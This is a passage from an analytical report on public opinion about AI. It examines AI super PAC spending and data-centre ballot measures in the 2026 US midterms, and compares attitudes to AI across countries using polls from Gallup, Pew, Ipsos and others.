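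Much of the money came from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million from investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Its main rival, Public First, supports stricter rules. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked both networks' spending for The Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the figures in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

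Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, although a primary should be a good place to look for issue voting because people can't simply choose their usual party. Lasher may have been the stronger candidate for other reasons, or the advertising may have damaged Bores without changing anyone's mind about AI. Democrats who wanted AI rules could also have assumed that any Democrat from Manhattan would vote for them, in which case the third condition would not have been met. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which may be true even though he lost.

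The super PACs were much more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. (The Intercept also found that it had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, so records of direct spending may not capture everything.)

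Both sides could claim some success in the midterms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) found that the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, which together spent $250 million, won every safe race they entered, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, which Public First called a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation.

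Neither record is much evidence of voters' views on AI. A group can build a winning record by backing candidates in safe races. Its losses are just as hard to interpret, because Republicans lost competitive races across the country that year. Many of the losing candidates it backed would presumably have lost even without the industry's support.

### How opposition to data centres grew

Opposition to data centres grew much faster than general worry about AI. Three pollsters each repeated a question within a year, and all three found that opposition had risen.

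| Pollster | Earlier | Later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson College | Dec 2025: 42% | Summer 2026: 63% | 21 points |
| Annenberg (own area) | Feb–Mar 2026: 49% | Jun–Jul 2026: 61% | 12 points |
| Quinnipiac (own community) | Mar 2026: 65% | Sept 2026: 72% | 7 points |

The largest change, in Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), came mostly from people who hadn't taken a side before. Support fell only from 33% to 27%, while the share who neither supported nor opposed data centres fell from 25% to 10%.

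Annenberg provides the best evidence that individuals changed their minds. Among the people who answered both of its surveys, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). The share of the full sample who were strongly opposed went from 31% to 44%, while the share who were somewhat opposed hardly changed. Opposition rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

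By the autumn, every poll found a majority against a local data centre, though its size depended on the question. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports an October CNBC poll in which 63% didn't want an AI data centre nearby and 13% would support one. About a quarter took neither side, which may explain why opposition was lower than in the Quinnipiac poll that EconoTimes cites. In the CBS exit poll on election day, 76% were opposed, including majorities of Democrats (87%), independents (78%) and Republicans (62%).

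In an AP-NORC poll, 53% of adults said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Democrats accounted for much of that rise.

### The local ballot measures

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres on 3 November, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other large developments.

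Lundry, who ran a tracker of these votes on election night, counts 47 measures, 46 of which went against data centres. The other count has 41 measures, and the two probably differ because it isn't always obvious what to include. Nine of Lundry's measures didn't mention data centres on the ballot, and one in the other count, from Kansas, was about battery storage.

The margins were large. Across about 260,000 votes, 73% went to the side that wanted restrictions. Lundry's averages vary with what the ballot asked.

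| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions on tax breaks for large data centres and passed with 87% of the vote. Voters were much more willing to reject data centres than to approve a procedure that might be used against one. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

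These landslides are compatible with the finding that 3% called data centres their top issue. A referendum covers one issue at a time, so a voter only needs a view on it, and doesn't have to care about it more than grocery prices or work out which party agrees with her. Party loyalty also has less influence, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in Newsweek's webinar that Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way.

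The places that voted weren't typical. Some had a disputed project, and in Wilmington residents had gathered signatures to force the vote. If turnout was close to the 2022 midterms' roughly 110 million, these voters were about 0.25% of the electorate. But national polls show opinion leaning the same way, so the direction of the result is probably not unique to these places.

### Bills, water and land, or AI itself

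Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to data centres rose while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell slightly. If voters were opposing data centres to express a fear of AI, the two should have risen or fallen together.

People who like AI dislike data centres nearly as much as everyone else does. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users were far less negative about AI's impact on the country than people who hadn't used it in the past month, but 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed building data centres in their own area. CNBC found a similar split among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. About 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause, but more opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home (40%) than supported one (29%).

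Opposition to data centres also rises the closer they are to home. Lundry describes a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town. Someone who opposed data centres because of the risk of catastrophe should oppose them everywhere, since an AI system is equally dangerous wherever it is trained, whereas problems with electricity prices, noise and water are worse nearby.

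When people give their reasons, they usually put local concerns first. In TrueDot's survey, 23% said their biggest worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, while 15% said harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. News reports on the ballot measures give similar explanations. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control.

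The order of the reasons is less certain. OpenAI might prefer complaints about bills, which a company can offer to pay, over complaints about its product. But researchers at the University of Massachusetts, who had no such sponsor, also found mainly local and environmental reasons. Their Talking Points Memo article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their community. When asked to explain in their own words, 28% cited environmental harm and 15% cited their quality of life.

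Concern about AI itself may still have played a part. A sizeable minority (15%) told TrueDot that AI's harms worried them most, and others may have had AI in mind without saying so. People in Cygnal's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* argues that the buildings have become a proxy for larger debates, including anger at technology billionaires. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% said the facilities themselves had.

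Concerns about bills, water and land explain more of the opposition to data centres than dislike of the industry, worry about jobs or a sense of having no say, though these probably made people angrier. None of this looks much like fear of extinction. People who did vote against a data centre because they feared AI could expect the vote to achieve little, since the developer can usually build somewhere else.

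### Whether data centres helped the Democrats

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and several had campaigned hard against data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had included tough positions on data centres in their platforms. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, nearly 20 times what Leading the Future had directly spent on the general election by late October.

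Most of these messages were about money. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown said Senator Jon Husted had given $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and beat him by about five points. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, so both candidates promised to protect people's bills. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centres than about living costs. Graham, who had received $4.5 million from the AI industry, also lost. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, wanted to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres.

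*An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes an advertisement in which the Pennsylvania Democrat Paige Cognetti compared data centres with the big companies that had once "left us with their mess to clean up". Her opponent, Rob Bresnahan, lost his seat.

A candidate who won after such a campaign may have won for other reasons. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory, though he thinks few people predicted its size. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump, whose approval rating was 34% in Quinnipiac's late September poll.

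CBS reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, and CBS News (2026) found the same in Ohio's Senate race. That would be true even if the issue hadn't moved any votes. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans had voted, and all had backed their own party, then with 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed, 58% of the opponents would still have voted Democratic. The more telling result is that most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a local data centre, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

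Newsweek's evidence has a similar weakness. When it published its analysis, 15 House Republicans had lost, and it rated 13 of them as AI boosters. But it doesn't compare them with the House Republicans who won. If most of the winners were boosters too, 13 out of 15 would be unsurprising. Members from competitive districts were also more likely to lose, whatever they thought about AI.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Hart Research conducted the poll, and the campaign group Climate Power released it. The advantage doesn't necessarily mean that Democrats gained votes from the issue.

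Reason cites one piece of contrary evidence. According to an analysis posted on X, Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. The message may have been weak, or candidates in harder races may have been more willing to try it. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to advertise. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, for example, became more sceptical as the election approached, but he still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a halt to new approvals.

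Even so, an issue can matter in a close race without moving many people. Brown's lead of about five points in Ohio would have disappeared if 2.5% of voters had switched from him to Husted. The 3% who named data centres as their top issue could have accounted for that lead only if nearly all of them would otherwise have voted Republican, which is very unlikely because Democrats were already more opposed to data centres. A better test would compare the swing to the Democrats in counties that faced a data-centre project with the swing in similar counties that didn't.

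## How opinion differs outside the United States

People in most other countries are less negative about AI than Americans are. Gallup surveyed 37 countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*) and found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Americans may be much more typical in the low priority they give AI, though few surveys in other countries have measured this.

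### Where people worry most

Gallup's survey, part of a study with Microsoft that will eventually cover 140 countries, asked about people's feelings towards AI, its expected effects, their use of it and whether they trust it to give accurate information. In 25 countries, a majority of those who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, a majority expected it to be good for their country. Leaving out people who hadn't heard of AI affects the results most in poorer countries. If half of a country's adults had heard of AI and 60% of them were optimistic, only 30% of all adults would be optimists.

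Western countries stood out for their worry about AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top. Negative feelings prevailed in three countries, but in none of these six, so many people there must be hopeful as well as worried. Diego-Rosell told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", but Egypt and Palestine are exceptions, and Gallup didn't yet have results for Germany or France.

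Pew Research Center asks people in other countries the same question about AI in daily life that it asks Americans. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries, and the table shows selected results. The last column is the remainder.

| Spring 2025 (US: June) | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
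| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 1% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Among those who answered, 26% of Indians and 29% of Germans were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap looks much larger among all respondents because a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI.

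In Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 37% of people across 37 countries were more concerned than excited about AI, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), up from 34% across 25 countries a year earlier. Because the two sets of countries differ, these medians don't establish a rise in concern. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) does report growing concern in some places. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed.

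Britain is one of the more nervous countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in the latest AI Monitor, a survey of 32 countries, 62% of Britons said that AI products and services made them nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and only 29% said they were excited by them. Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately, so people can report both. In its 2025 survey, the averages were 52% excited and 53% nervous.

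YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found in August 2025 that 31% to 36% of respondents in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States thought AI's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

Some patterns from American polls also appear in all nine countries. Between 45% and 66% of people in each country thought AI would destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 16% to 27% of workers worried about their current job. Asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 9% to 16% of people chose AI, compared with 53% to 65% who chose nuclear war.

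### When pollsters disagree about a country

Italians were as concerned about AI as Americans in Pew's survey but were among the more positive nationalities in YouGov's. Brazilians were also close to Americans in Pew's survey, but GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that they were among the most confident that AI would improve society in a survey by the British research firm Public First.

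These questions differ, but the samples may matter too. Pew interviewed Italians by telephone and Brazilians face to face, whereas YouGov uses online panels. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* found that in Greece, 20% of people online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. An internet survey could therefore easily miss some of the most worried people, particularly where many older adults are seldom online.

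A survey that Google published found 69% of Mexicans more excited than concerned about AI. In Pew's survey, 13% of Mexicans were more excited, 47% felt both equally and 5% gave no answer. Even if the last two groups had all chosen "more excited", the total would be 65%, so the lack of a middle option in Google's survey can't explain the whole difference. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, or Google, which sells AI, may have reached people who liked technology more.

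### South Korea expects losses without dread

In 2025 South Korea had the smallest share of people mainly concerned about AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, it tied with Australia for the largest share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs, at 76%, compared with 71% in the United States and 46% in the median country. South Koreans may expect to benefit in other ways, or think the country can cope with the job losses. Their opinion of AI had probably also worsened by 2026, because South Korea and Israel both had more excited than concerned people in 2025, but only Israel did in 2026.

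In a survey by the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a collaboration of research institutes, about 82% of Filipinos were worried that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs within ten years. This was the highest share among the 29 countries in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), where the average was 60% and the United States was at 68%. But when Pew asked for a forecast of jobs over 20 years, more Filipinos said they weren't sure than predicted fewer jobs. Worrying about job losses and predicting them evidently don't always go together.

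### What polls in China can show

Pew's 2025 survey didn't include China, so the best comparison comes from Ipsos. In the Ipsos results used in Stanford's AI Index for 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, so the Chinese figure doesn't show how a typical adult there feels.

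A further problem with polls on politics in China is that people may fear the consequences of criticising the government. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* When asked directly, over 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. The researchers also used list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it. Support measured this way was between 50% and 70%.

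In China, saying that an AI product makes you nervous is much less risky than criticising the Communist Party, so the 83% may need little correction. But the government promotes AI as a national goal, and asking people whether it regulates AI well would mean asking them to judge the government. American and Chinese polls on trust in AI regulation would therefore not be comparable, even with identical wording.

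### Whether AI is a priority elsewhere

Gallup asked people in 107 countries an open question similar to the one it asks Americans: "According to you, what is the most important problem your country is facing currently?" According to Axios, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country between March and October 2025. In the median country, 23% named the economy, 10% work, 8% politics and 7% safety. The economy came first in 71 countries, and politics came first in nine, including the United States.

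Neither AI nor technology is among those four leading themes. Gallup sorted the answers into 12 categories, but its summary lists only those four, so technology may have had its own category. If it did, its median share was no higher than the 7% for safety. As in the United States, some answers about work could reflect fears about AI, but Gallup links that category to unemployment and to the quality, stability and dignity of jobs.

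The British evidence is weaker. YouGov's regular tracker lets people pick up to three of the country's most important issues from a fixed list. In 2025, the list included transport and pensions but not AI, so the tracker couldn't measure how many Britons would have chosen it.

Public First, a firm unrelated to the American political group of the same name, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and got a very different result. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. This is the best evidence that AI can rank high outside the United States. It is compatible with Gallup's finding because Gallup asked about a country's main problem at present, while Public First asked about the future and let people count AI as one of several concerns. Public First's share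 is similar to the 35% of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was important to their vote.

People in most countries seem to give AI low priority when answering open-ended questions, but high worry about AI seems less widespread. It is unknown whether AI has changed how people vote in other countries, because none of these surveys included a question about it.

### Income

Researchers have repeatedly found that people in richer countries are less optimistic about AI. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* compares Ipsos data with GDP per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country with GDP per person below $36,000, respondents overall expected more benefits than drawbacks, while most of the sceptical countries were richer. Singapore was both rich and optimistic. A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries also found that those in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's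 economic effects.

Concern about AI was only weakly linked to national income in Pew's 2025 results. On average, 36% of people were mainly concerned in the 16 high-income countries and 32% in the nine middle-income ones. Leaving out people who gave no answer narrows the gap to 37% against 35%. Brazil was among the most concerned countries, and South Korea, Israel and Japan were among the least. Income seems to matter more for expectations about jobs, since the countries where fewer people predicted job losses in 2026 were mostly poorer. Part of that gap comes from poorer and less educated people being unsure.

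The study of workers offers three reasons for the link, all hard to test. Poorer countries may see AI as a way to catch up, workers in richer ones may know more about its risks, and AI may threaten the service jobs that are more common in rich economies. The evidence on the second reason is mixed. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited. In South Korea, 39% of this group were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But TechSpot reports that people who were highly aware of AI were also more concerned about jobs.

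Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* finds that excitement about AI correlates with a more hopeful economic outlook. This may be because people welcome new technology when they expect to share in the gains, or because generally cheerful people give positive answers to both questions.

### Trust, use and mood

Poushter and colleagues found that people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In India 89% trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. But at least four in ten Indian adults must have had that trust without having heard even a little about AI. They could hardly have been judging AI policy, so their answer probably reflects trust in the government generally, which could still make a new technology less frightening.

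Experience with AI is also an uncertain explanation for these differences. Gallup found that frequent AI users tend to trust it more and worry about it less, but Diego-Rosell says the survey can't show whether the use or the attitudes came first. Use also can't easily explain the divide that YouGov found. Across its nine countries, the share of people who had used AI for personal reasons ranged from 54% to 71%, as did the share of workers and students who had used it for work or study.

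Diego-Rosell suggests that a country's general mood may also affect the answers. People living through war or hardship might report negative feelings about almost anything, which would help explain the results in Egypt and Palestine. Researchers could check this by asking about several technologies and seeing whether the answers about AI differ.

### Styles of answering

People in different countries may also use the same answer options differently. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995), Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson tested this with secondary-school students. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint of a scale more often than those in the United States and Canada, and Americans chose the extremes most often. The differences were too small to change how the groups' average answers compared.

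Pew's results fit this pattern, as South Korea and Japan had the largest shares choosing the middle answer. But a preference for the middle answer can't explain how everyone else split between concern and excitement. The United States had five mainly concerned people for every mainly excited one, while Britain had three, Japan had fewer than two and South Korea had fewer than one.

All these explanations concern differences between countries, which are a small part of the differences between people. Bautista and colleagues estimate that country accounts for only 5% to 7% of the variation in answers to three questions about AI and robots. They use a logistic model, in which the share is:

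country share = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + 3.29)

The model assigns a variance of 3.29 to individuals within a country. Even if differences between countries account for only 6% of the total variance, national averages can differ widely. If 60% of people in the average country were worried about jobs, the figure would fall between 49% and 70% in about two thirds of countries. Countries in the ISSP survey held their interviews at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, so some of the variation between them may come from how much people had heard about AI by then.
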